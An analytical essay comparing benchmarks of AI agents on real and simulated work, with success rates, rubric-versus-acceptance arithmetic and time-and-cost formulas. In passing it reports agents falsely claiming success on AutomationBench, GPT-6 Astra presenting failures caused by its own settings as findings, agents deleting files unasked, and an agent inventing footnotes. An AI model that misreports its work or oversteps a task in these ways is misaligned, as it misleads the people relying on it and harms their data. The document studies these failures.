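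Zapier, a company that connects business applications, made AutomationBench to test agents that work across several of them. In one of its tasks, a deal with a customer called Meridian Corp has closed, and the agent must record it as won and notify the right team. The customer database holds three deals with similar names. One spreadsheet lists both an outdated and a current exchange rate, another has an outdated customer tier, and an email contains the rule about whom to notify. After the agent stops, a program checks whether the data meets six conditions, including that no notice went to any of three wrong teams. The agent must meet all six.

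*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) reported a best score of 9.9% in April, for Claude Opus 4.7. By November, the top scores in six areas on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranged from 39.2% in human resources to 68.0% in operations. Different models led in different areas, and the six top scores average about 56%, so no single model can have scored much above that overall.

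The table compares these benchmarks with the Remote Labor Index.

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Interaction | Scoring | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly past freelance projects | None with the client | People judge the whole deliverable | 15.8% | July 2026 |
| SWE-Lancer | Upwork software jobs | None with the client | Software tests, or the manager's choice | 26.2% coding, 44.9% management | February 2025 |
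| UpBench | Simple Upwork jobs | None on the first attempt | People check criteria; all essential ones must pass | 39.8% | November 2025 |
| TheAgentCompany | Tasks the researchers wrote | Software and simulated colleagues | Mostly programs; all checkpoints must pass | 30.3% | 2025 |
| APEX-Agents | Tasks professionals wrote for invented projects | Files and software | AI judge; all criteria must pass | 24.0% | 2026 launch |
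| JobBench | Tasks based on duties workers want to delegate | Files and web | AI judge; share of credit earned | 45.9% | May 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' past projects | Desktop software and command line | Mostly programs; full marks needed | 24.0% (43.4% on a later version) | June 2026 (autumn 2026) |
| AutomationBench | Invented tasks based on customers' workflows | 47 simulated applications | Programs; all checks must pass | 9.9%, later 39% to 68% by area | April and November 2026 |

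### The same models on paid and invented work

Whether the work was paid or invented explains little of the difference in scores. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of UpBench's paid jobs, 18.3% of APEX-Agents' invented tasks and 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks at the invented software company, 19.9% of UpBench's jobs and 0.8% of the index's projects. For both models, scores differed more between UpBench and the Remote Labor Index, which both use paid freelance jobs, than between UpBench and a simulation.

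The APEX-Agents results also give reason to doubt that AI handles office work well and fails mainly at design. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval but passed only 23.0% of APEX-Agents' tasks, which come from banking, consulting and law and mostly need a written answer. Longer tasks can't explain the lower score, because experts who had not written the APEX-Agents tasks took an average of 1.4 hours on the 96 they attempted, while the median task in GDPval's gold subset takes 5 hours.

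Some of that drop probably comes from the need to find the right files, and some from how the two benchmarks define success. GDPval compares a deliverable with a professional's, so one with a mistake can still win if the professional's is worse. On APEX-Agents, missing one criterion fails the task, regardless of how a professional would have done. Vidgen and colleagues report how long the 96 attempts took but not how many met every criterion, so how far GPT-5.2's 23.0% is from an expert's score is unknown.

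Progress on GDPval also carried over only partly to the other two benchmarks. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's score rose by 32 points on GDPval, by about 5 on APEX-Agents and by less than 1 on the Remote Labor Index. Unfamiliar file types could explain the small rise on the index, but they don't explain the small rise on APEX-Agents, whose files are mostly documents, spreadsheets, slides and emails.

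The ranking of the models can also change. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 24.0% on Agents' Last Exam at launch, slightly ahead of Fable 5 in Claude Code at 22.0%. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 passed 38 projects and GPT-5.5 passed 15. Claude's advantage in architecture and animation evidently matters less on a test made up mostly of other work.

### Who decides how hard the work is

A simulation's designers can make its tasks as hard as they like. In AutomationBench, the clearest case, Shepard and Salimans "hardened" any main task that proved too easy, for example by adding irrelevant records, giving wrong entries similar names, or including strict company rules that override the obvious choice. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 1.5% on the main tasks but 97% on a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions. When models were given hints about which functions to call, even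 Haiku completed about 80% to 100% of the tasks. It could apparently perform the individual actions but couldn't work out which ones were needed.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a similar decision. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on ten easy tasks in a business-management program, such as creating sales orders and finding the cheapest supplier. To challenge it, the researchers added constraints until each task involved at least five constraints and five decisions. Many of the resulting tasks were hard even for people to solve without a computer. An average over the easy and hard tasks would depend mainly on how many of each the researchers included.

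The hard tasks can still be realistic, since real spreadsheets contain outdated exchange rates and Zapier based its tasks on workflows that real customers had tried to automate. But the company drew on cases in which customers had given negative feedback about its agents, and then made the tasks even harder. The launch score of 9.9% therefore reflects performance on jobs that were already likely to go wrong, and is weak evidence of the share of ordinary office workflows that AI could handle.

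Selecting tasks that current models fail can also put those models at a disadvantage. The experts who wrote APEX-Agents' tasks could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response. Those three models later scored 18.3%, 18.4% and 18.4%. The two models that scored higher, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, were not among those the experts used. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, which could account for its lead, but Gemini 3 Flash surprisingly beat Gemini 3 Pro, a larger model from the same family. A likely reason is that the experts had tuned some tasks to Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes.

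That would be possible only if models make different mistakes, and on AutomationBench they do. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same score at launch, yet Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Claude completed. A new model can therefore gain some points on a hardened benchmark just because its weaknesses differ from the ones the designers targeted. This may explain part of the steep rise in AutomationBench scores between April and November, although a rise that large probably also reflects much better models.

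Li and colleagues filtered JobBench in the opposite direction. They ran several agents many times on each candidate task and kept it only if the agents, between them, had earned more than 90% of the credit. This removes impossible tasks and faulty criteria, but also any fair task that every current agent fails. They also made an easier set of 65 tasks, with fewer conflicting sources and no need for web research, and agents scored 26 to 31 points higher on it.

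People who build tests from commissioned jobs also choose the difficulty when they decide which jobs to keep. Upwork's researchers looked for simple jobs with clear requirements, while Mazeika and colleagues left out most writing because AI could already do much of it. Both teams found plenty of suitable work on the same platform. A few hundred jobs chosen this way aren't necessarily representative of the market, even though clients paid for them.

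### What each kind of test can show

Simulations let researchers observe what an agent does before it delivers a result. On APEX-Agents, agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 attempts, although no task called for it. A reviewer of finished freelance work would see only the new files and might not learn that an old one had been deleted. AutomationBench showed that agents often claim success when they have failed. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 72% of its failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%, so an employer who relied on the agent's own report would miss most of these failures.

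Because a simulation can start from the same state each time, researchers can also change one feature and measure the effect. For instance, they could run the Meridian task with and without the outdated exchange rate, or tell the agent where to find the email about notifications. Newer simulations also span multiple tasks or days. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) links professional assignments so that an agent can use what it learned in one to do the next. It also describes ClawMark, a benchmark in which the software's contents change during a job lasting several days.

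A simulated workplace is limited to what its designers thought of. Xu and colleagues say that their tasks are fairly simple because programs have to grade them, and that they largely invented the tasks from their own experience of such workplaces. The simulated colleagues exist to help with the task, while real colleagues have work of their own and may misunderstand the question or give an outdated answer. An agent could do well with the simulated colleagues and still struggle in a real office.

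Commissioned jobs come with a price, evidence that a person could do the work, and details that the designer of a simulated workplace might not think to include. When an agent fails a Remote Labor Index project, the price gives at least a rough idea of how much the work was worth. A failed task at a simulated company has no price, and it might represent five minutes of work or a week.

But the client who accepted the human's work never sees the AI's, so other people have to judge it. SWE-Lancer's management tasks use the original manager's decision as the correct answer, but that manager was judging proposals from people. The job is also fixed once the client has written the brief.

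Upwork could combine the two approaches. It has the messages that clients and freelancers exchanged during jobs, though its researchers left them out of UpBench for privacy reasons. With the clients' permission, researchers could use those messages to build a simulated client, let an agent ask it questions and send it drafts, and then pay the real client to judge whether they would have accepted the final version.

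## Partial credit and acceptable work in tests on an organisation's own tasks

When an organisation tests AI on its own work, the judges are people who would have to use the result, so they don't have to imagine what a reasonable client would accept. Epoch AI ran three tests of this kind in 2026. AI failed almost all of the work, even though the reports, charts and data tools that Epoch's staff produce look more like GDPval's tasks than like the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

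### Three tasks from one researcher's job

In February, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) described how Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three tasks to AI agents. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get the agents to do each one, and counted a task as done only if he would have used the result.

The first task was to rebuild the web page where visitors can change the settings of GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation, and see graphs of the results. Claude Code had the academic paper, the original page and a description of each graph. It quickly built a working site that looked good, but many of the predictions were far from the real model's, and the site lacked a feature for comparing different settings.

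For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a newsletter article on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, using a survey's questions and results. Its first draft had no graphs or links and left out some of the survey questions. Ho then gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, more help than GDPval or the Remote Labor Index allows. Claude added the graphs and links, but so many small errors remained that he would rather have rewritten the article from scratch.

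The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. Ho finds this tedious and spends about two hours on it. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, moved the main text to Substack but left out some of the footnotes and invented the rest. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

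Ho picked tasks that he expected to be fairly hard for AI, so the three failures are weak evidence of how much of his job AI could do. He expected the failures to be temporary, and gave AI a 50% chance of managing the web page by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by about the start of 2029. For the end of 2026, he put the chances at 10%, 10% and 5% respectively.

### Eleven tasks and a rubric

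By October, Epoch had expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

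*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored the results with rubrics based on what Epoch expects from its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. None of the work was good enough for that, and Epoch would have rejected every piece or asked for changes if an employee had submitted it.

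One of the failures was a chart. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, but included so much information that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. The standard was again unstated, because the examples show what Epoch likes but don't state the rule behind it.

Another task included a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set the token budget, the limit on how much text a model can generate, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setting had caused them. Anyone who trusted the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion about the models, even if the rest of the work was good.

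The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Hong and colleagues also removed one task, making a basic chart, because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The claim that every task failed leaves this task out. If the original set was the other 11 tasks plus this one, the best model's acceptance rate would have been one in 12, or about 8%. A test that drops tasks as AI masters them will keep showing near-total failure even as AI improves, so readers need to know how many tasks were dropped.

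In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch tasks. None met the employee standard. Epoch could not use the work of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra unchanged, even though they were the two highest-ranked models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on the index, eight points more than Fable 5.1 had in October.

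### How work can score 65% and still fail

A rubric score is an average over requirements, while a manager who wants to use the work without changes needs all the important ones met at once. The chances multiply, as they do for the steps of a long job. If a report has 20 independent requirements and the AI meets each with probability p, then

chance of meeting all 20 = p²⁰

The average rubric score is simply p, but the chance of a faultless report is much lower.

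| Average rubric score | Reports that meet all 20 requirements |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

On these assumptions, raising the rubric score from 65% to 90% would still leave at least one fault in nearly nine reports in ten. Raising it to 99% would make most reports faultless. AI could therefore improve for a long time without producing much work that people can use unchecked, and then become useful rather suddenly.

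A score of 65% also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, models may be earning their points on the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

Real requirements are not independent, though. Faults often have a common cause. If an agent opens the wrong spreadsheet, the total, the chart and the conclusion may all be wrong. Some tasks are also easier than others from start to finish. Both effects concentrate the faults in fewer reports, so more reports have none. But requirements can also conflict, which makes it harder to meet them all at once. For example, a chart has to be complete and uncluttered, and an agent that adds information to make it complete may clutter it.

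A rubric score can't be converted into an acceptance rate without knowing how the faults are distributed across reports. If reports have 20 requirements and meet each one 95% of the time, they average one fault each. The rubric score is then 95%, whether every report has exactly one fault and none is faultless, or 5% of reports fail every requirement and the other 95% are faultless.

None of the 11 deliverables in Epoch's results was acceptable, so each must have had at least one fault that mattered. The average score of about 65% doesn't show this, because seven perfect deliverables and four worthless ones would have given about the same average, and Epoch could then have automated more than half of the tasks.

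Requiring a perfect rubric score can be too strict, since a manager might overlook a slightly awkward heading. But an average score can be far too generous, because it may count misreading an experiment as one missed item among many. Mazeika and colleagues dropped rubrics for much the same reason, and the same caution applies to JobBench's scores.

### Code that passes its tests and code that people accept

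Software allows a more direct comparison, because the same code can go through an automatic test and a human review. In open-source projects, a developer proposes a change in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version of the code. METR has twice compared test results with the decision a maintainer would make.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

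Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other problems with code quality. One did not correctly implement what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken.

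All 15 pull requests had at least three of these five kinds of fault, but each kind was so common that most pull requests would have had several by chance, so this doesn't prove that the faults had a common cause. Except for errors in the code's main function, METR found the faults about as often in code that passed the tests as in code that failed them. The tests were therefore a poor guide to everything else a maintainer cares about, though only four pull requests passed, which is very few to judge from.

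Both projects have unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not their maintainers. METR (2026) addressed the second problem by recruiting four active maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI pull requests for 95 tasks from the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote the code, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, a fault in all four passing pull requests in 2025.

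METR also mixed in 47 human pull requests that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so even good human work often fails a second review. To allow for this, METR divided the AI's acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

After this adjustment, the AI's acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below its test score on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. Together, the two differences imply the following averages.

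| Measure | Approximate average for the five models |
|---|---|
| Code passes the automatic tests | 58% |
| Maintainers would merge it | 23% |
| Maintainers would merge it, adjusted for human work | 33% |

The adjustment depends on only 47 human pull requests. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted difference between about 16 and 29 points. Across that whole range, the tests overstate how much of the code is ready to use.

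Fussy reviewing doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The maintainers also estimated how close each pull request was to being ready. When METR counted every pull request rated more than 80% ready as a success, the AI's adjusted scores were still only about half its test scores. Some of the rejected code had poor style, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the original problem.

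METR does not conclude that AI is unable to write acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. Newer models may also do better. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the automatic tests barely measure.

### What one small institute's tasks can show

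Epoch's tests are much smaller than METR's second study, and 11 failures out of 11 give only a rough estimate of the success rate. An agent that could do 15.8% of such tasks acceptably, Fable 5's rate on the Remote Labor Index, would still fail all 11 about 15% of the time. The October result is therefore consistent with AI being about as good at Epoch's work as at freelance projects, or somewhat better or worse.

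Epoch also chose the tasks and set the standard for acceptable work itself. Other organisations may need less originality or care less about how a chart looks. An accounting firm might find that AI can do more of its routine work, or that a single wrong figure matters even more than it does at Epoch.

Judges may grade work more harshly if they know AI did it, especially when the job is their own. Ho knew in February, because he ran the agents himself. If the October judges knew too, some of the missing 35% could be due to bias. Bias is unlikely to explain the worst failures, since an experiment that cuts off 22% of its runs is faulty whoever designed it. METR's maintainers also rejected a lot of AI code without knowing where it came from.

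"Rejected or revised" also covers very different outcomes, since an editor may ask for one clearer label or reject the whole article. Human drafts need changes too, and Ho says he usually gets plenty of helpful comments on his own. An organisation repeating the test could mix its employees' first drafts with the AI's, hide who wrote each one and see how often each group needs revision. If only 68% of the human drafts passed, as with METR's merged code, the AI's failures would count slightly less against it.

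Epoch's tests help explain the disagreement between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index mainly because most of their tasks involve text, data, charts and code, so AI's trouble with 3D models and video can't be the main reason it failed them. However, the models had to find more of the context themselves than on GDPval, and Epoch judged whether it could use their work as it stood, rather than whether it preferred that work to someone else's. The results also strengthen the suspicion that employers would send back some of the GDPval work that experts called "acceptable but subpar".

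## What a success rate means for time and cost

An AI that often fails can still be worth using if checking its work takes much less time than doing the job. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated how much time and money GDPval's experts would save by trying a model first. In one scenario, an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and uses it if it is good enough. Otherwise the expert does the whole job by hand.

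expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's working time, R the expert's review time, H the time the expert needs to do the job alone, and w the model's success rate. On the gold subset, H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With a success rate of 39.0%,

expected time = 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

That is 44 minutes less than 404, a speed-up of 1.12 times. The 90-fold figure would apply only if every deliverable were usable and nobody had to check it.

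The same formula works for cost. At median wages, an expert's time costs $361 for an average task and $86 for a review, while GPT-5 costs about 76 cents per task. GPT-5 alone is 474 times cheaper than the expert, but trying it first makes the job only 1.18 times cheaper. In this table, values below 1 mean the expert would have done better without the model.

| Model | Success rate | Speed: model alone | Speed: try once | Speed: keep trying | Cost: try once | Cost: keep trying |
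|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

Trying the model saves time only if the work it spares the expert, w × H, is more than the time it adds, M + R. The break-even success rate for GPT-5 is therefore

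w = (M + R) ÷ H = 113.5 ÷ 404 ≈ 28%

The break-even success rate for cost is about 24%. GPT-4o is well below the break-even rates for both time and cost, and o4-mini is barely above the one for time. A small rise in the success rate can therefore turn a model that wastes time into one that saves it.

Review also limits how much time a very good model can save. If GPT-5 succeeded every time, the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each deliverable, and the speed-up would be only 3.6 times. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend a growing share of their time checking AI output as models get better.

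### Asking the model again

In the main scenario of Patwardhan and colleagues, the expert asks for another attempt after a failure and does the job by hand only after n failed attempts. The expected time is then

expected time = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) ÷ w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

With GPT-5, two attempts give a speed-up of 1.21 times and three give 1.28. The "keep trying" columns in the table show the limiting case, where the expert never gives up and the expected time is (M + R) ÷ w.

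The break-even rate is the same for any number of attempts, because further attempts add to whatever time one attempt saves or loses on average. One attempt with GPT-4o loses time, so further attempts lose more.

These calculations assume that the model is as likely to succeed on the fifth attempt as on the first. OpenAI's small gain from best-of-four sampling suggests that a model often repeats its mistakes, which would make the formula too optimistic. Patwardhan and colleagues think the formula is too pessimistic, because the expert would improve the prompt after each failure and review the next version faster. Both effects are plausible, and the estimates for many attempts are much less certain than those for one.

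### Ties and long tasks

In the formula, w counts only deliverables that experts rate better than the human one, but the 39.0% for GPT-5 almost certainly includes ties. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* shows OpenAI's headline chart with 38.8% for GPT-5 next to 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, and Claude's figure counts wins and ties. TechRadar mistakenly describes the chart as showing wins only. OpenAI later put GPT-5's wins alone at 35.5%.

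Using 35.5% would reduce GPT-5's speed-up from 1.12 to 1.08 times. Ties matter more for later models. If GPT-5.2 took as long as GPT-5 and its work needed the same review, its speed-up would be 1.75 times counting ties and 1.28 times without them. On the same assumptions, the 83.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 would give a speed-up of 2.2 times.

Ties should count here, since an expert has no reason to redo work as good as their own. An expert in a hurry might also accept slightly worse work. If about 82% of GPT-5's work is usable, a rough estimate from the severity ratings, its speed-up would also be about 2.2 times. A model's benefit therefore depends a great deal on how good the work has to be.

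The published speed-ups are too high because they are calculated by multiplying averages. GDPval's win rates fall as tasks get longer, so the model tends to succeed on the tasks that save the expert the least time. As an invented example, suppose that half the tasks take 120 minutes and half take 688, and that GPT-5 succeeds on 50% of the short ones and 28% of the long ones. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the speed-up falls from 1.12 to 1.03 times.

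The review time could be too high or too low. It comes from the first time each expert graded a task, so it includes reading an unfamiliar brief and its files, which an expert working on their own project would already know. But the graders also had a professional's deliverable for comparison, which someone using AI to do the work would not have.

### The same formula for freelance projects

Applying the formula to the Remote Labor Index requires a review time for freelance work. As an illustration, the figures below assume that review takes 27% of the human working time, as it does in GDPval. They leave out the model's working time because a freelancer can do something else while it runs. An average project takes a human 28.9 hours, so a review would take 7.8 hours.

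Manus succeeded on 2.5% of projects, so trying it first would save an average of 0.7 hours of work per project but add 7.8 hours of review. At Fable 5's 15.8% success rate, the saving rises to 4.6 hours, which is still less than the review time. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Manus (2.5%) | Fable 5 (15.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of everything | 0.80× | 0.90× |
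| Quick rejection of bad work, full review of good work | 1.01× | 1.12× |
| Full review, but failed work saves a quarter of the job | 1.00× | 1.11× |
| Full review, but only of projects the AI can do | 1.02× | 1.13× |

The second row assumes that a freelancer can reject bad work in 11.4 minutes, the average time the index's evaluators spent on a project. This is realistic for an empty file or an eight-second video, but less realistic for a hidden fault like the one in GPT-5.5's bathroom design. If slightly more than half of Fable 5's failures took a full review to detect, trying the model first would again lose time. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as AI work improves, so a better model may fail less often, but each failure may take longer to find.

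The third row drops the assumption that failed work is worthless. To break even with a full review, Fable 5's failed deliverables would have to save about 13% of the work on those projects, and Manus's about 25%. A freelancer could perhaps keep most of Fable 5's ring and rebuild the crude prongs. But a malformed 3D model may save nothing, and an hour spent trying to repair it would add to the loss.

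The last row assumes that the freelancer knows in advance which projects the AI can do. Nobody can predict this perfectly, but people learn from experience. A freelancer who has seen an agent separate vocals from music successfully ten times may reasonably use it for that job again. Even with perfect selection, the freelancer would finish the whole set of projects only 1.13 times as fast, because they would still do the other 84% by hand. A freelancer with mostly suitable jobs would gain much more.

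### Dollars earned and autoflation

Mazeika and colleagues have two economic measures of their own. The first, dollars earned, adds up what the human deliverables cost on every project that an agent passed:

dollars earned = sum of cost(H) over the projects passed

No client paid the agents, so these figures are the prices of the human work that the AI could have replaced. An agent that passed every project would earn $143,991.

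| Agent | Projects passed | Dollars earned | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 (command line) | 4 | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | 0.6% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 | 0.1% |

Manus's six projects were worth $287 on average, less than half the index's average of $632.60. This is only weak evidence that agents do better on cheap work, because a few very expensive projects raise the index's average and a random six would usually miss them. But the lower average means Manus would have saved clients about 1.2% of their spending, not the 2.5% its success rate might suggest. Scale Labs lists a rate of 15.8% for Fable 5 without a dollar total, so the share of spending it would have saved could also differ from its rate.

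The second measure, autoflation, is the fall in the total cost of all 240 projects if clients always used the cheapest method that worked:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful cost for each project ÷ sum of cost(H))

The cheapest successful cost of a project is the human's price or the cost of the cheapest AI that passed, whichever is lower. An AI that fails is treated as having an infinite cost, so if every AI fails, the human's price applies. Suppose humans charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and an AI can do only the second, for $2. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $802, so autoflation, the percentage fall in total cost, is 19.8%.

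Autoflation had reached about 4% by October 2025, according to Neurohive's news article *Remote Labor Index: Top AI Agents Successfully Complete 2.5% of Freelance Projects*. This is more than three times Manus's 1.2% because autoflation combines the successes of all the agents. The six agents in the table together earned $5,768, also 4.0% of the total. Autoflation counts each project only once, so if it covers only these six agents, they must have passed almost entirely different projects.

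To get that 4% in practice, a client would have to know which agent to use for each project or try all six on every project. At an average of $2.34 per deliverable, those 1,440 attempts would cost about $3,370, more than half of the $5,768 saved. Checking them at 11.4 minutes each would take about 274 hours, and paying a reviewer $9 an hour would use up the rest of the savings. Autoflation includes the cost of a successful AI attempt but not the cost of failed attempts or review.

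Model costs also matter more with newer agents. If Fable 5's successes were of average value, trying it would save about $100 per project before costs. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project, and most projects stayed below that limit. But an average model cost of $100 would cancel the saving, even before counting the cost of checking the work.

Both dollar measures are also sensitive to the most expensive project, which cost $22,500. One success on it would add almost 16 percentage points to autoflation, about four times the combined effect of every success at launch. Mazeika and colleagues checked every pass by hand partly because a single false pass could distort the figure. Scale Labs also has a measure called cost savings, which averages the percentage saved on each project and counts every failure as zero. In the three-project example it would be 33%, compared with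 19.8% for autoflation, because the $200 project counts as much as the $700 one. When AI attempts are very cheap, cost savings is almost the same as the automation rate.

### Costs that the formulas leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which can cancel the savings even if they are rare. Experts called about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, or roughly 1.8% of all its deliverables. If we assume reviewers miss one in ten of those, about one task in 550 would end in an undetected catastrophe. Trying GPT-5 first saves an average of $54 per task, so an average loss of about $30,000 per undetected catastrophe would cancel the savings. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than that, while an insulting email to a customer would usually cost much less.

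Other omissions make AI look worse than it should. The formula counts the time spent reviewing the AI's work but not the professional's, although supervisors often check that too. If the professional's work also needed 109 minutes of review, GPT-5's speed-up would rise from 1.12 to 1.20 times, and the break-even success rate would fall from 28% to 22%. The analysis also assumes that the professional's work is always acceptable. When it is not, the employer must pay for corrections, which raises the cost of not using AI. However, faulty human work can also make AI look better, because it is easier to beat.

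The formula also leaves out the time it takes to write the brief. GDPval's briefs give the model the full context, but an expert who does the job alone doesn't need to write down what they already know. GPT-5 saves an average of 44 minutes per task, so a brief that took 44 minutes to write would cancel that saving.

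## What the results imply for the dispute over AI's usefulness

If trying GPT-5 first saves experts about a tenth of their time, as estimated by OpenAI's formula, companies that use AI should be noticing the savings. But the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, who sits on Upwork's advisory council, says in a company press release that "adoption is everywhere, but productivity gains are still hard to see" (Upwork, 2026). He and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, and most firms reported little measurable impact so far. GDPval supports those who attribute this to diffusion lag, while the Remote Labor Index supports those who attribute it to measurement error.

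### Good deliverables and slow organisations

The case for diffusion lag is that if AI's reports and spreadsheets are nearly as good as an expert's but the economy has barely changed, the obstacle is probably that organisations need time to change their rules and habits. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore call adoption rates, usage patterns and GDP growth "lagging indicators" of AI's impact. According to Transformer, GDPval may end up as "an early warning signal" of job losses.

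The history of electricity shows that a useful technology can spread slowly and take time to raise productivity, but early productivity figures look much the same for an overrated one. Researchers could tell the two apart by following firms that keep using the same model. If those firms got more out of it each year as they reorganised their work, the model must have had the ability from the start. But firms keep moving to better models, so their gains could come from either the new models or the reorganised work.

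If adoption really is everywhere, the delay would have to be in rearranging work around AI, as it was with electric motors, rather than in buying it. Hayden Brown, who runs Upwork, said that 63% of clients name a lack of AI skills as the main obstacle to their plans (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*). Upwork sells access to people with those skills, so it has a reason to favour that explanation.

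More seriously, GDPval may itself overstate how useful AI is, because it leaves out tacit knowledge and the work of finding context and dealing with other people. Suppose a manager spends three hours finding out what a report must cover and two hours writing it. An AI that writes perfect reports instantly would save two of the five hours, minus the time the manager spends writing down what the AI needs to know. Even a company that immediately adopted an AI with a perfect GDPval score might therefore see only a modest gain.

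In 2025, agents could complete only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so slow adoption, or diffusion lag, could explain little of why clients still paid people for such work. Fable 5 has since completed 15.8%. If clients keep paying people full price for the kind of project it completed, diffusion lag becomes a more plausible reason. But GDPval scores were a poor guide to when this rise would come. GPT-5.2 scored 32 points higher than GPT-5 on GDPval but completed only two more Remote Labor Index projects.

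### Failed projects and inflated scores

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from the 2025 results that AI systems were "far from capable" of doing the varied work of remote freelancers on their own. Some commentators go further and treat the index as evidence against benchmarks in general. A reader who signs as Foundation's Edge did so in a November 2026 comment on the article by Hong and colleagues about Epoch AI's tests. The reader pointed out that GPT-5 scores 57% to 58% on cognitive tests in ten areas but completed 1.7% of the freelance projects, and concluded that "readiness tracks the floor".

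On this view, a job needs several abilities at once, so the weakest one determines whether the job gets done, and an average score doesn't show it. According to the same reader, GPT-5 would score about 24% on a measure that penalises uneven ability. That is still 14 times its automation rate, so unevenness, at least as this score measures it, leaves much of the difference unexplained.

Hong and colleagues give more specific reasons why benchmarks can mislead. Designers often set the difficulty to show progress over earlier models, not to compare AI with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train their models for the test. The first two criticisms apply to many exams but hardly to GDPval, whose judges spend over an hour comparing the AI's work with a professional's. The third could apply to GDPval, though nobody has shown that it does.

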